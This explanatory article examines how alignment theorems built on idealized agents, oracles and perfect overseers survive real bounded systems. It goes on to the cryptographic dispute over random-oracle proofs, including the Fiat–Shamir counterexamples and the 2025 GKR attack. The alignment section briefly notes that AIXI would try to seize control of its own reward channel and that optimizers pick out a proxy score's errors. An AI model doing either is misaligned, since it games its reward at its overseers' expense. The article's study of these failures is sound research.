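# Idealized assumptions in AI alignment theory, and which results survive without them

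## Idealized theorems and the systems they are meant to describe

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what their designers or users intend. In some of this work, researchers describe an agent, or a person overseeing one, mathematically and prove that it will learn the truth, accept correction or reach the right answer. These proofs often assume agents and overseers that cannot exist, such as reasoners with unlimited computation, learners whose starting hypotheses include the truth, and people who never choose wrongly. An idealization is an assumption of this kind, made for the sake of the proof although everyone knows it is false of any real system. The instantiation is the real, bounded agent or overseer that takes the place of the ideal one. The idealization gap is the difference between what the theorem guarantees for the ideal agent or overseer and what holds for the instantiation.

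Since the 1990s, cryptographers have used theorems and attacks to argue over security proofs that treat a hash function (a public routine that turns any data into a short string) as if its outputs were random. Real hash functions are not random, so these proofs may not hold for the systems that use them. Alignment theory has the same problem with a wider range of idealizations.

### When the premises are only nearly true

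A theorem guarantees its conclusion only when its premises hold. If a premise is even slightly false, the conclusion may still be true for some other reason, roughly true, or badly false, and the proof alone is not enough to determine which.

Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, traces this problem in physics to Pierre Duhem, who pointed out in the early twentieth century that measurement never fixes a theory's inputs exactly. With a thermometer accurate to 0.2°C, a reading of 10°C fits true temperatures of 9.99°C and 10.01°C equally well. Duhem held that a deduction from "exactly 10" is therefore useless to a physicist until someone proves that its conclusion stays approximately true when the premise is only approximately true. His example of a deduction that can never pass this test came from Jacques Hadamard, who in 1898 studied a particle sliding without friction on a surface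 shaped roughly like a bull's head, with the horns and ears stretched to infinity. Arbitrarily small changes in the starting position and velocity determine whether the particle stays in a bounded region forever or goes off to infinity, so no improvement in measurement will make the answer usable, even though the mathematics is correct.

Following Duhem, Fletcher holds that one may infer that the world has a property because a model has it only if all sufficiently similar models have it too. What counts as similar depends on the inquiry. In alignment, much of the argument depends on that choice, since an agent whose beliefs are close to the ideal agent's may still act quite differently.

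Whether a guarantee survives without its idealized assumptions can also depend on how its conclusion is worded. An agent that knows the exact value of every option will pick the best one. Now suppose its estimate of each option can be off by at most ε. With ε = 0.01, it may estimate two options worth 1.00 and 0.99 at 0.99 and 1.00 and pick the worse one, so it is no longer guaranteed to pick the best option. But it still loses at most 2ε by its choice, because the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's and each estimate is within ε of the true value. This second guarantee shows graceful degradation, meaning that it weakens by a stated amount when the assumption fails by a stated amount, and the original guarantee returns in full as the error goes to zero. With a large enough error, it can also become a vacuous bound, one that is true but uninformative. If all values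 lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.5, the bound is 1, and no agent could lose more than that.

### Policies, priors and four kinds of oracle

Most of the theorems concern an agent that acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation and a numerical reward, and its task is to make the total reward high. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history of what the agent has seen and done. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would.

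The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts from a prior, which assigns a probability w(ν) to each hypothesis ν about the environment before any data arrive. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a new weight proportional to w(ν) · ν(h), where ν(h) is the probability that ν assigned to the observations and rewards in h, given the agent's actions. A Bayes-optimal agent makes this update and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the hypotheses by their current weights and over possible futures. The calculation may run over infinitely many hypotheses and futures. A hypothesis that starts with weight zero keeps weight zero whatever the data, so proofs usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses with positive prior probability. The reward is also idealized, since designers rarely have the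 quantity they care about and the agent instead optimizes a proxy reward, a measured or learned stand-in for it.

The word "oracle" has four unrelated uses in this literature.

- A random oracle is an imaginary public function whose output on each new input is random, and which returns the same output whenever that input recurs. Cryptographers put a hash function in its place.
- In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that answers questions no program can answer in general, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. No machine can instantiate it. A bounded program can at best get some of the answers right.
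- A human-judgment oracle is a model of the human judge as a black box that returns an answer to each question put to it. Its instantiation is a person with limited time, who may misread the question or fall for a bad argument.
- An oracle can also be a predictor, meaning an AI system whose only job is to forecast or to answer questions. This is a kind of machine that people might build, though thought experiments often grant it perfect accuracy.

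### Unbounded analysis and its critics

*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, defends the study of agents that nobody could run. Its central example is chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon published the first paper on computer chess, which gave a method for perfect play by searching the entire tree of legal moves. The tree is finite because a game is a draw once fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could complete the search, and Shannon also described a bounded substitute, which scores a midgame position by counting the pieces and searches a smaller tree. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, which required several further insights, such as alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

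The text contrasts Shannon with Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no arrangement of gears could play chess. Poe reasoned that a chess position, unlike a line of algebra, does not determine what comes next. He lacked the idea of a search tree, and faster gears would not have given it to him. The text argues that someone who cannot solve a problem even with infinite computing power is still confused about what the problem is, and certainly cannot solve it with less.

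*Unbounded analysis* gives other reasons. When an agent is fully specified, its author cannot deny what follows from the specification. Once Marcus Hutter had written down AIXI, a formal agent with unlimited computation, others could point out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel. More capable systems may also have fewer quirks. Early chess programs played oddly, while modern ones seem simply to make good moves. And some behaviours that worry alignment researchers, such as an agent designing its own successor, were hard to represent in any toy program that would run. That last reason is the weakest today. According to a comment on the text, its picture of "current" algorithms is a decade old.

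The same text also describes what can go wrong. Nobody can run the code, so errors that a failed run would expose may go unnoticed. An author can also avoid the one thing that was confusing, and a warning sign of this is that the paper was too easy to write. One way to avoid it is to simplify it away. For example, a model of how an agent could trust a successor that shares its goals might let the agent simulate the successor exactly. The agent then has to be larger than the successor, which excludes the case of interest, where the successor is at least as capable as its designer. Another way is to put the confusing part in a term that is left unexplained. An author might write the agent's expected utility as a part it can calculate plus a symbol for the effects of actions that damage or alter the agent itself, but give no method for computing the symbol.

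Critics doubt that care of this kind is enough. A description of ideal reasoning helps engineers only if they can get from it to a working system, and they may fail for several reasons. The approximation may require too much computation, or it may lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Describing a neural network as a rough approximation to ideal Bayesian prediction may reveal nothing about how the network works or where it will fail. Real training also differs from the mathematics in ways the model omits, such as finite step sizes and rounded numbers. Critics also say they know of no case in which an axiomatic account of an ideal agent fixed or prevented a fault in a real one. Some conclude that researchers should instead experiment on existing models and work to ensure that engineers can survive their mistakes and try again.

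The complaint is older than AI. Glasner (2019), in *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind*, quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz's warning that "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad". By "uniform" Schwartz means formulae and theorems. He quotes Keynes, who objected to formal economics that assumes strict independence between its factors and loses all authority without that assumption. Keynes thought that a writer can keep the necessary reservations in mind in ordinary prose, but that nobody can do so through several pages of algebra that set the awkward terms to zero.

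The chess example supports the defenders only in part. Shannon's search tree survived as a practical design, but his guarantee did not, since Deep Blue won a match while falling far short of perfect play. Chess is also a single success chosen in hindsight, so we can learn little from it about how often an unbounded solution leads to a bounded one. An idealized result may clear up a confusion even if its guarantee never applies to a real system, so defenders who show that a result is clarifying have not shown that its guarantee applies.

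### Limits and partial improvements

Some ideal agents are limits, reached by letting computing time or data grow without end. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012) gives a reason to treat such limits with care. Norton calls an inexact description of a system an approximation, and reserves "idealization" for a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the original inexactly. For example, a body of unit mass falling from rest in a thin medium with friction coefficient k has speed (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), which is close to gt early in the fall. The formula gt is an approximation, while a body falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, is an idealization. One can always discard the imaginary body and keep the formula, but there may be no suitable imaginary body for a given formula. If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer capsule, its ratio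 of surface to volume tends to 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder. If the sphere is stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid, the shape again tends to the infinite cylinder, but the ratio tends to 3π/4, about 2.36. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid therefore gives an error of about 15 per cent, and lengthening the ellipsoid further does not remove the error. Similarly, a theorem about an agent with infinite computation describes large finite agents only if their behaviour tends to that of the infinite one, which has to be proved separately.

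A system that meets more of the ideal conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets fewer, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, restates their theorem as a result about maximization in general. When a smooth function of several variables is maximized under a constraint, the optimum satisfies a condition on the rate of exchange between each pair of variables. If something blocks one of these conditions, the best remaining point will usually violate the others as well, even where they could still be met. The same problem can arise for an agent that estimates the harm of its actions at half the true size but that its designers, by luck or tuning, have made count harm double. The two errors cancel, so the agent acts well. If its designers correct only the double counting,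 it will take an action with a benefit of 7 and a true harm of 10, because it now counts the harm as 5. The theorem does not apply where the variables contribute to the total separately, and Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that it concerns ratios between quantities that trade off. If basic goods simply add up and more of each is always better, the attainable state closest to the ideal may well be the best one. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* argues that second-best problems do arise for rational belief in some Bayesian settings.

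### Errors that accumulate and errors that an optimizer finds

Small errors can also accumulate over time. Suppose that at each step an agent takes the ideal action with probability 0.99, given that it has done so at every step before. The probability that it follows the ideal course for 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and for 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004. To stay on course for 100 steps with probability 0.99, the agent would have to take the ideal action with a probability of roughly 0.9999 at each step.

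The condition "given that it has done so before" matters. If one knows only that each step, taken alone, matches the ideal 99 times in 100, the chance of a perfect 100-step run can be anywhere from zero, if every run contains exactly one error, to 0.99, if all the errors fall in the same one run out of a hundred. A cautious theorist who does not know how the errors cluster will add up their probabilities. This bounds the probability of any error by 1 over 100 steps and by 2 over 200 steps, and both bounds are vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

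The loss from a departure depends on whether the agent can recover. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on the ideal course and has a 1% chance of slipping at each step. If the agent loses only one step's reward after a slip and then returns to the course, the expected loss over 100 steps is 1. If the first slip is irreversible and the agent earns nothing from that step on, the expected loss is about 37.

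All these slips happen by chance, but an optimizer's errors don't, because it selects options by the same score that contains the errors. Suppose there are a million options, each with a true value between 0 and 1, and a learned score is exactly right on all but one, which it overrates by 1,000. The average error is 0.001. Someone who picks options at random will pick the overrated one about once in a million draws, while an optimizer that takes the highest score will pick it every time. The error under optimization, meaning the error at the options an optimizer picks, is therefore 1,000, a million times the average error.

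This effect can occur even when no option is unusual. If every option has the same true value and each score adds independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of 100 scores overstates its option's value by about 2.5 on average, the highest of 10,000 by about 3.9, and the highest of a million by about 4.9. The overstatement therefore grows as the search covers more options. The 2ε guarantee avoids this problem only because it assumes an error of at most ε on every option. A test on a random sample of options cannot establish that bound, because it measures the average error.

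### Four verdicts

When a bounded and approximate assumption replaces an ideal one, the original guarantee can meet one of four fates.

- It survives with a stated bound. Someone has proved how much the guarantee weakens for a given amount of error, and the bound is not vacuous at realistic sizes of error. The 2ε result is of this type so long as ε is small.
- It survives in restricted form. The guarantee still holds, but only for a narrower class of environments, agents or questions, or for a weaker conclusion.
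- It fails under approximation. This verdict needs a counterexample or a proof: an instantiation that meets the relaxed assumption and breaks the guarantee. That the old proof no longer goes through is not enough, since another proof might.
- It is unknown. Nobody has proved a version for bounded systems, and nobody has shown that there cannot be one.

Whether a theorem survives depends on which assumption replaces the idealized one. For example, the guarantee for an agent with imperfect estimates holds if the error is small on every option, but not if it is small only on average.

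## The random oracle model and schemes that no real hash function makes secure

A hash function's output has a fixed length. SHA-256, for example, returns 256 bits whether its input is a password or a film. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share an output, and cryptographers want these collisions to be very hard to find. Block (2026), in *CS 594*, a university course on cryptography, defines collision resistance by a game. The attacker receives the key that selects one function from a family, runs for a feasible time, and wins by producing two different inputs with the same output. The family is collision resistant if every such attacker has only a negligible probability of winning. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it eventually falls below 1/p(k) as the security parameter k (roughly the key length) grows.

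Cryptographers expect much more of a hash function than this. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, gave examples for MD5, a hash function of the time with 128-bit outputs. They expected it to be hard to find a short input that equals its own hash, or one whose hash contains more than 120 ones. They knew of no formal definition that captured most of these expectations and were not sure that anyone could find one. They proposed that cryptographers instead treat the hash function as a random function when proving schemes secure.

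### Proofs by reduction

Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that a scheme is secure. They usually prove that breaking it is at least as hard as solving some problem that has resisted long study. Such a proof gives a reduction, a program that solves the hard problem by calling, as a subroutine, any algorithm that breaks the scheme. If no efficient algorithm solves the problem, then no efficient attacker breaks the scheme. The reduction has to work with every possible attacker, so it treats the attacker as a black box, choosing its inputs and reading its outputs without relying on its inner workings.

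*What is the Random Oracle Model and why should you care?* (Green, 2011) uses RSA signatures as an example. In the RSA problem, N is the product of two secret primes, e is an exponent, and M is a number. The task is to find S such that S^e = M mod N, meaning that S^e leaves the remainder M when divided by N. This is easy for someone who knows the primes, and cryptographers assume that nobody else can do it when N is large enough. In the simplest signature scheme, the signer publishes N and e and signs a number m with an s such that s^e = m mod N. A forger cannot easily sign a given message, but can easily choose a signature s first and compute the message m that it signs. With the toy values N = 33 and e = 3, the forger picks s = 5 and computes 5³ = 125, which leaves the remainder 26 when divided by 33, so 5 is a valid signature on the message 26.

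Signers therefore hash the message first and choose s so that s^e = H(m) mod N, where the hash function H returns a number between 0 and N − 1. A forger who starts from s now needs a message whose hash is s^e mod N. This looks hard, but there is an obstacle to proving it by reduction. The reduction has to solve the RSA problem for one particular M, while the attacker chooses which message to forge. A forgery solves the problem for the hash of that message, which is unrelated to M.

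### One random function for everybody

In Bellare and Rogaway's method, the designer first defines the security goal in a model where all parties, including the attacker, can query the same random function. The designer then finds an efficient scheme for that model, proves that the scheme meets that goal, and replaces each query with a call to a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway called the last step heuristic and wrote that they trusted it from experience.

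The table of a random function on 256-bit inputs would have 2^256 rows, far too many to write down. In the random oracle model, nobody needs the whole table, because the oracle can fill in each row at random when a party first asks for it.

An attacker in this model can compute a hash only by querying the oracle, so a reduction that runs the attacker can take the oracle's place and answer the queries itself. Zhandry's *Quantum Random Oracle Model, Part 3* lists three advantages. The reduction can read the inputs the attacker queries, it can read the corresponding outputs, and it can choose those outputs as it goes along, which cryptographers call programming the oracle. To keep the attacker from noticing, the answers must look random, and a repeated query must get the same answer.

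Programming removes the obstacle in the RSA proof. Each time the attacker asks for the hash of a message, the reduction picks a random r, records it, and answers M · r^e mod N. The answer looks random because r is random. If the attacker later forges a signature s′ on that message, then s′^e = M · r^e mod N, so dividing s′ by r gives the S that the reduction needs. In the toy example, suppose M = 26 and r = 2. The reduction computes 26 × 8 = 208, which leaves remainder 10, and answers 10. The attacker's forgery is also 10, because 10³ = 1,000 leaves remainder 10. Dividing the forgery by r gives 5, and 5³ = 125 leaves remainder 26, which is M.

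Real attackers may also obtain honest signatures on messages of their choice before they forge one. The reduction just described cannot supply these, since it would already need S to sign a message whose hash is M · r^e. In Bellare and Rogaway's own proof, the reduction picks one of the attacker's n hash queries at random, as a guess at which message the forgery will be on, and answers it with M. It answers each of the others with r^e for a fresh random r, which makes r a valid signature on that message. The reduction aborts if the attacker asks for a signature on the guessed message or forges one on a different message.

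An attacker that forges with probability δ therefore yields a solver that succeeds with probability at least (δ − 2^−k)/n, where k is the length of the hash in bits. This bound weakens as the attacker makes more hash queries. An attacker that forges half the time after a million queries yields a solver that works about once in two million attempts, so N has to be large enough to make even that success rate implausible.

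### Why no real function will do

A real hash function has a short public description, so the attacker can run it privately and the reduction does not receive the queries. The reduction also cannot set a message's hash to M · r^e for an r it has chosen, because a function such as SHA-256 fixes every message's hash in advance. Green objects that the argument covers only attackers "who kindly tell us whatever and whenever they need to hash".

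This also means that someone might find a way to break every real version of a scheme without finding a way to solve the hard problem its random-oracle proof rests on, as Ran Canetti points out in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, by Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998).

Real functions can have a weaker kind of randomness. Without a pseudorandom function's short secret key, nobody can feasibly tell its outputs from random ones. If the attacker can't query the oracle directly, designers can usually replace it with a pseudorandom function and prove the resulting scheme secure under standard assumptions. But anyone who checks a public signature has to compute the hash, so the key would have to be public, and anyone could then predict every output.

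The random-oracle proof still rules out some attacks on the real scheme, which Block describes as those that do not depend on specific properties of the hash function. Such an attack would work just as well with a random function, and the proof shows that no attack works in that case. Attacks that use the hash function's code or structure remain possible.

Bellare and Rogaway knew that MD5 has a pattern that a random function lacks. For any string x there is a string y such that, for every z, one can compute the MD5 hash of x, y and z joined together from z, the length of x and the hash of x, without knowing x. They recommended safer variants, such as a hash function with its output cut short. They also warned that it is easy to contrive a scheme that is secure in the model but fails with one particular hash function, because the scheme refers to that function. They thought a well-chosen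 function ought to work for any scheme not deliberately designed with that function in mind.

### The Fiat–Shamir transform

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to build signatures from identification schemes, in which a prover convinces a verifier that it knows a secret key without revealing the key. *Provable Security 06* illustrates the method with the Schnorr identification protocol. Arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and g is a number whose powers repeat after q steps, where q is also prime. The prover's secret key is x, and its public key is Y = g^x.

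1. The prover picks a random r and sends R = g^r.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge c and sends it.
3. The prover sends s = r + cx mod q.
4. The verifier accepts if g^s = R · Y^c.

A toy example uses arithmetic modulo 23, with g = 2 and q = 11. If x = 3, then Y = 2^3 = 8. With r = 5, the prover sends R = 2^5 mod 23 = 9. If the challenge is 4, the prover answers s = (5 + 4 × 3) mod 11 = 6. The verifier accepts because 2^6 and 9 × 8^4 both equal 18 modulo 23.

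The prover must send R before learning c, because a cheater who knew c first could pick any s, compute R = g^s / Y^c, and pass the check without knowing x.

Fiat and Shamir removed the verifier from the exchange. To sign a message m, the prover picks r and computes R as before, then computes the challenge itself as c = H(R, m), the hash of R and m. The signature is the pair (R, s). Anyone can recompute c from R and m and make the same check. If H behaves like a random function, a cheater cannot choose c first and then find a suitable R, because any change to R changes c unpredictably.

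However, a cheater can try many values of R without a verifier seeing the failures. Bellare and Rogaway bounded this risk for proofs with one-bit challenges in which someone trying to prove a false statement can prepare for either challenge but not both. In their version, the prover runs 2k copies in parallel, hashes all the first messages together, and uses the 2k bits of the hash as the challenges. A cheater who makes T hash queries succeeds with probability at most T · 2^(−2k). With 128 copies and 2^60 queries, this bound is 2^−68.

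The security proof for Schnorr signatures uses programming more drastically. The reduction runs a forger until it produces a signature, then rewinds it to its query for H(R, m) and returns a different answer, c′. If the forger succeeds again, the reduction has two valid responses for the same R. Subtracting them gives s − s′ = (c − c′)x mod q, and dividing by c − c′ gives the secret x. In the toy example, a second challenge of 7 leads to s′ = (5 + 21) mod 11 = 4, so 2 = −3x mod 11 and x = 3. With a real hash function, H(R, m) has only one value, so the reduction cannot return a second answer.

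### A signature scheme that gives away its key

Canetti and colleagues (journal version 2004) asked whether any real function could safely replace the random oracle in every scheme that is secure with one. For a single fixed function f, the answer is no. A scheme can include a party that receives a message m, queries the oracle on m, and reveals its secret if the oracle returns f(m). A random oracle with 256-bit outputs returns f(m) with probability 2^−256. If f replaces the oracle, the party always reveals its secret.

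An obvious remedy is to choose the function after the author has designed the scheme. Canetti and colleagues therefore considered families of functions, with one function f_s for each seed s. When users set up the system, they draw s at random and then publish it. The author cannot know s in advance, so the trick above no longer works.

But the attacker knows s and can use it as an input. For a random oracle O and any given s, the probability that O(s) = f_s(s) is 2^−256 if outputs have 256 bits. When f_s replaces O, the equation is always true. So every family that accepts inputs as long as its seeds has a pattern that an attacker can find at once but would almost certainly never find with a random oracle. Canetti and colleagues used this pattern to build a bad signature scheme in three steps, starting from any scheme secure in the random oracle model.

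A signature scheme can be modified so that it fails when one particular family of functions f_s, indexed by a seed s, replaces the random oracle O. To sign a message m, the modified signer first treats m as a seed and checks whether O(m) = f_m(m). If so, it outputs the secret key. Otherwise, it signs m as usual. With a random oracle, an attacker who tries a million messages has about a 2^−236 chance of getting the key. If the users replace the oracle with f_s and publish s, the check always passes on the message s, so the attacker gets the key by asking for a signature on s. But the scheme is certain to fail only with this family, and the users could choose another.

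The second scheme prevents that by letting the attacker choose, through the message, which family to test. Canetti and colleagues list all programs by number and read each message as a pair (i, s), meaning program i with seed s. The signer runs that program on the message and reveals the key if the result equals the oracle's output. This single scheme fails with every hash function, because the program for whichever one the users choose is on the list, and the attacker can submit its number and seed.

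But the signer may have to run any program, and no single polynomial bounds the running times of all efficient programs. If the signer stopped each program after n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, the construction would not rule out hash functions that take longer to compute. Canetti and colleagues set the limit at n^(log n), which eventually exceeds every polynomial. For n = 1,024, this is 1,024^10, or 2^100 steps. The scheme therefore doesn't meet the definition of a signature scheme, which requires it to be efficient.

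**Short proofs of long computations.** In the third scheme, the attacker does the computation and sends the signer a short proof of the result. Silvio Micali had already constructed such proofs in the random oracle model. The time to check a proof depends on the logarithm of the step limit, which is only 100 for a limit of 2^100 steps. The time to produce one depends on how long the program actually runs, not on the limit, so the attacker can produce the proof efficiently if the hash function is efficient.

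A message now has three parts, i, s and π. The signer queries the oracle on (i, s) and checks whether π proves that program i with seed s outputs the oracle's answer within the step limit. If it does, the signer outputs the secret key. The verifier makes the same check and accepts any signature on such a message, so the attacker can also forge a signature without contacting the signer.

With a random oracle, an attacker would have to predict a random output or find a convincing proof of a false prediction, and both are infeasible. When a real hash function replaces the oracle, the attacker's prediction is true, so the attacker only has to prove a true statement. Micali's proofs of true statements pass the check whatever function is used, so the attack works even if the proofs are no longer sound, meaning that someone could also use them to prove false statements.

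Ueli Maurer, Renato Renner and Clemens Holenstein later found a version that does not need such proofs. The message contains a program and a time limit written in unary (t marks for t steps), so the signer's work stays polynomial in the length of the message. If the program is n bits long, the signer runs it on the inputs 1 to 2n + 128 and reveals the secret key if every output matches the oracle's. There are 2^n programs of n bits, and each matches a random oracle on all these inputs with probability at most 2^−(2n+128), even if the outputs are only one bit long. The probability that any n-bit program passes is therefore at most 2^−(n+128), and the total over all lengths is less than 2^−128. Even unlimited computing time would not help an attacker, since almost certainly no such program exists. But if SHA-256 replaces the oracle, a JavaScript implementation of SHA-256 in fewer than 8,192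 bits passes the test, and the signer reveals the key.

Canetti and colleagues altered a public-key encryption scheme in the same way, assuming that one secure in the random oracle model exists. In the altered scheme, decrypting a specially prepared ciphertext reveals the secret key. They noted that the technique applies to practically any cryptographic task.

Allowing only inputs shorter than the seed stops the attacker from submitting the seed whole, but not from submitting it in pieces. Canetti and colleagues could not rule out functions that avoid all such rare patterns in a single input and output, when the two together are shorter than the seed. But if patterns may involve many inputs, the attacker can submit the pairs (1, first bit), (2, second bit) and so on through the seed, and the outputs all match those of f_s. With k-bit seeds and outputs of at least two bits, a random function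 matches at least one seed in this way with probability at most 2^−k. A Fiat–Shamir signer uses the same seed for every message it signs, so limiting the length of each input does not exclude patterns of this kind.

### An identification scheme that the transform breaks

The 1998 scheme was designed to query an oracle. In 2003, Goldwasser and Kalai showed in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* that the transform can also make insecure an identification scheme that is secure without an oracle. Their scheme is a three-message exchange with a random challenge, but its Fiat–Shamir version is insecure with every efficient hash function.

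The verifier accepts a prover that knows the secret key or one that can show it knew the challenge in advance. In the interactive scheme, the second way to pass is useless because the verifier picks the challenge at random after the prover's first message. After the transform, the challenge is the output of a public program, so anyone can show that they knew how to compute it. The program for the hash function may be longer than the scheme's messages, so the prover has to commit to it in a short string and later give a short proof that it outputs the right challenge. The hard part of the construction is fitting the commitment and proof into three messages.

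In the same year that Goldwasser and Kalai published their counterexample, Boaz Barak, Yehuda Lindell and Salil Vadhan conjectured that the transform can be made safe for three-message proofs that even a cheater with unlimited computing time cannot fool. The counterexample does not contradict this conjecture, because its interactive scheme is secure only against cheaters with limited computing time.

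### A failed general rule

These theorems show that some schemes with a random-oracle proof are insecure with every real hash function. A random-oracle proof therefore does not, in general, guarantee that a scheme stays secure when a real hash function approximates the oracle. Better hash functions do not reduce the problem, because the attack on the 1998 scheme works no matter how good the hash function is.

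The theorems do not show that ordinary schemes are insecure. Canetti and colleagues called their own schemes "unnatural" and wrote that they did not mean to suggest that schemes in the literature are insecure. The RSA scheme described above never treats a message as a program, so their attack does not apply to it. But its random-oracle proof does not show that it is secure with a real hash function.

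A rule that covered only ordinary schemes would have to define "ordinary". Shai Halevi, one of the three authors, explained that this is hard because almost any scheme has an altered copy that is just as secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. The rule would have to admit the original and exclude the copy. Cryptographers have mostly had to judge for themselves whether a scheme looks contrived. In 2025, researchers attacked a Fiat–Shamir proof system that looked much less contrived.

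## The dispute over what random-oracle proofs are worth

Cryptographers' disagreement about random-oracle proofs began in the 1998 paper, long before that attack. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi agreed on their theorems but drew different lessons from them, so they ended the paper with three separate conclusions.

Canetti concluded that the random-oracle model is a bad abstraction for analysing security, despite its apparent success. Cryptographers usually analyse a protocol as a few computers exchanging messages, and leave out the network and the operating system. Canetti accepted that abstraction because most cryptographers believe that a protocol that is secure in such an analysis has at least some secure implementation, whereas a scheme with a random-oracle proof may have no secure implementation at all.

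Goldreich regarded a random-oracle proof as a sanity check. Designers should drop a scheme that is insecure even with a random oracle, but he thought they learn nothing about real implementations when a scheme passes. He advised authors to leave such proofs out of their papers for the time being, because too many readers overrated them.

Halevi considered three explanations for why schemes designed in this way kept resisting attack. He dismissed the first, luck. The second was that attacks exist but are hard to find, since a random-oracle proof rules out a broad class of attacks that probably includes the easy ones. He thought this less likely with every year that passed without a break. The third was that the schemes in use might share some unidentified feature that makes them safe. Halevi said he would much rather see standards built on schemes with random-oracle proofs than on schemes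 without them. He therefore counted the schemes' resistance to attack so far as evidence, while Goldreich held that every scientific deduction needs a rigorous justification.

### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

In *The random oracle model*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) gave the record still more weight. Looking back over twenty years, they found no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates a weakness in the real protocol. They also described several protocols that were changed to avoid random oracles and ended up with weaknesses the originals did not have. This can happen because a proof without random oracles still covers only the attacks in its security definition and rests on some hardness assumption. A designer who alters a scheme to make such a proof possible may expose it to an attack that the definition leaves out.

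They also argued that accepting random oracles lets designers make some protocols less dependent on random number generators, which may be faulty. In Schnorr signatures, for example, the signer needs a fresh random r for each message. If a faulty generator produces the same r twice, anyone who sees the two signatures can work out the secret key by the same subtraction that the security proof uses after rewinding a forger.

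The signer can avoid this by computing r as a hash of the secret key and the message. Different messages then get unrelated values of r, and nobody without the key can compute them. A proof that this is safe would naturally treat the hash as random, because its input includes the key that the signature must protect. But the signer could instead compute r with a pseudorandom function that has a separate secret key, so this repair does not require a random oracle.

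The choice is starker for the two schemes that Koblitz and Menezes compared at the end of their paper, ECDSA+ (their modification of the standard signature scheme ECDSA) and a modified Schnorr signature. Both have security proofs in the random oracle model and in the generic group model, which similarly treats the scheme's arithmetic as a black box. A designer who rejected these models would have had no known proof for either scheme.

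*On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) had already replied to an earlier article by the same two authors. They reason that a scheme proved secure with a random oracle is also secure with a function such as MD5, because the replacement seems insignificant. Goldreich objected that they cannot say which property of the random oracle the proof uses, so they cannot know whether MD5 has it. He did not object to simply conjecturing that the real scheme is secure, only to presenting the proof as support for that conjecture. He thought intuition especially unreliable in cryptography, because the attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for situations the designer did not foresee.

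The two sides also disagreed about contrived counterexamples. In Goldreich's account, his opponents took them as a sign that researchers had looked for natural ones and failed. He answered that researchers often do not look, and that a contrived example may expose a mistake more clearly than a realistic one. Suppose someone defines encryption as secure if it makes the whole message hard to recover. A scheme that encrypts only the second half of the message meets this definition. Nobody would use it, but it shows that the definition is wrong. He also pointed out that views of what is contrived can change. Cryptographers once thought it far-fetched that an attacker could get any ciphertext it chose decrypted, but such attacks later harmed real systems.

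Goldreich compared the random oracle model to the bronze serpent in the Bible, which Moses made to cure snakebites and King Hezekiah destroyed centuries later because people had begun to worship it. Goldreich thought it best to abolish the model, or at least to attach a strong warning to it, though he still approved of using it as a sanity check.

Much of this dispute comes from asking different questions. Goldreich asks whether a proof in the random-oracle model implies that the real scheme is secure, and the 1998 theorems show that it does not. Koblitz and Menezes ask whether people who relied on that inference have been harmed. An engineer choosing between a scheme with a random-oracle proof and an otherwise similar scheme that nobody has analysed can prefer the first without contradicting Goldreich, since it has passed a check that the other might fail.

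### A standard proof system that accepts false statements

In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov gave Goldreich's side a more natural example. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, compute slowly, so outside computers do much of the work and post Fiat–Shamir proofs that they did it correctly. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) reports that the three researchers could make a commercially available proof system certify false statements, whichever hash function it used.

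The system is based on the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Goldwasser and Kalai had also built the 2003 counterexample. A prover uses the protocol to show that a given program produces a stated output. The program is written as a circuit, a layered network of additions and multiplications. The verifier tests the prover's claims about these layers by comparing polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of degree at most 4 agree at no more than four points, so in a number system with 2^124 elements a false polynomial passes one comparison with probability at most 2^−122. But a cheater who knows in advance that the test point is c can add X − c to the true polynomial, producing a false polynomial that passes because it matches the true one at c, though nowhere else.

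In the interactive protocol, a cheater cannot know the challenge c in advance. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, the challenges come from a public hash function, which makes an attack possible.

1. The attacker writes a program that contains the code of the hash function.
2. The attacker hashes the finished program and gives it this hash as part of its secret input. The attacker can't simply write the hash into the program, because that would change the hash.
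3. The program uses the hash to compute the challenges and arranges its internal values so that they pass the checks at those points.
4. The verifier accepts an output that the program did not produce.

The attack works against every hash function because the attacker can copy the function's code. A random oracle has no code to copy, so a proof in the random-oracle model can rule out the attack.

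The attacker has to control the program as well as the input, but can hide the malicious part in a program that does something useful. In Quanta Magazine's illustration, a student replaces a homework-grading program with another that gives exactly the same grades. The student can then feed it wrong answers and "prove" that it graded them as correct. Checking the new program's grades would not reveal the substitution, so someone would have to inspect its code.

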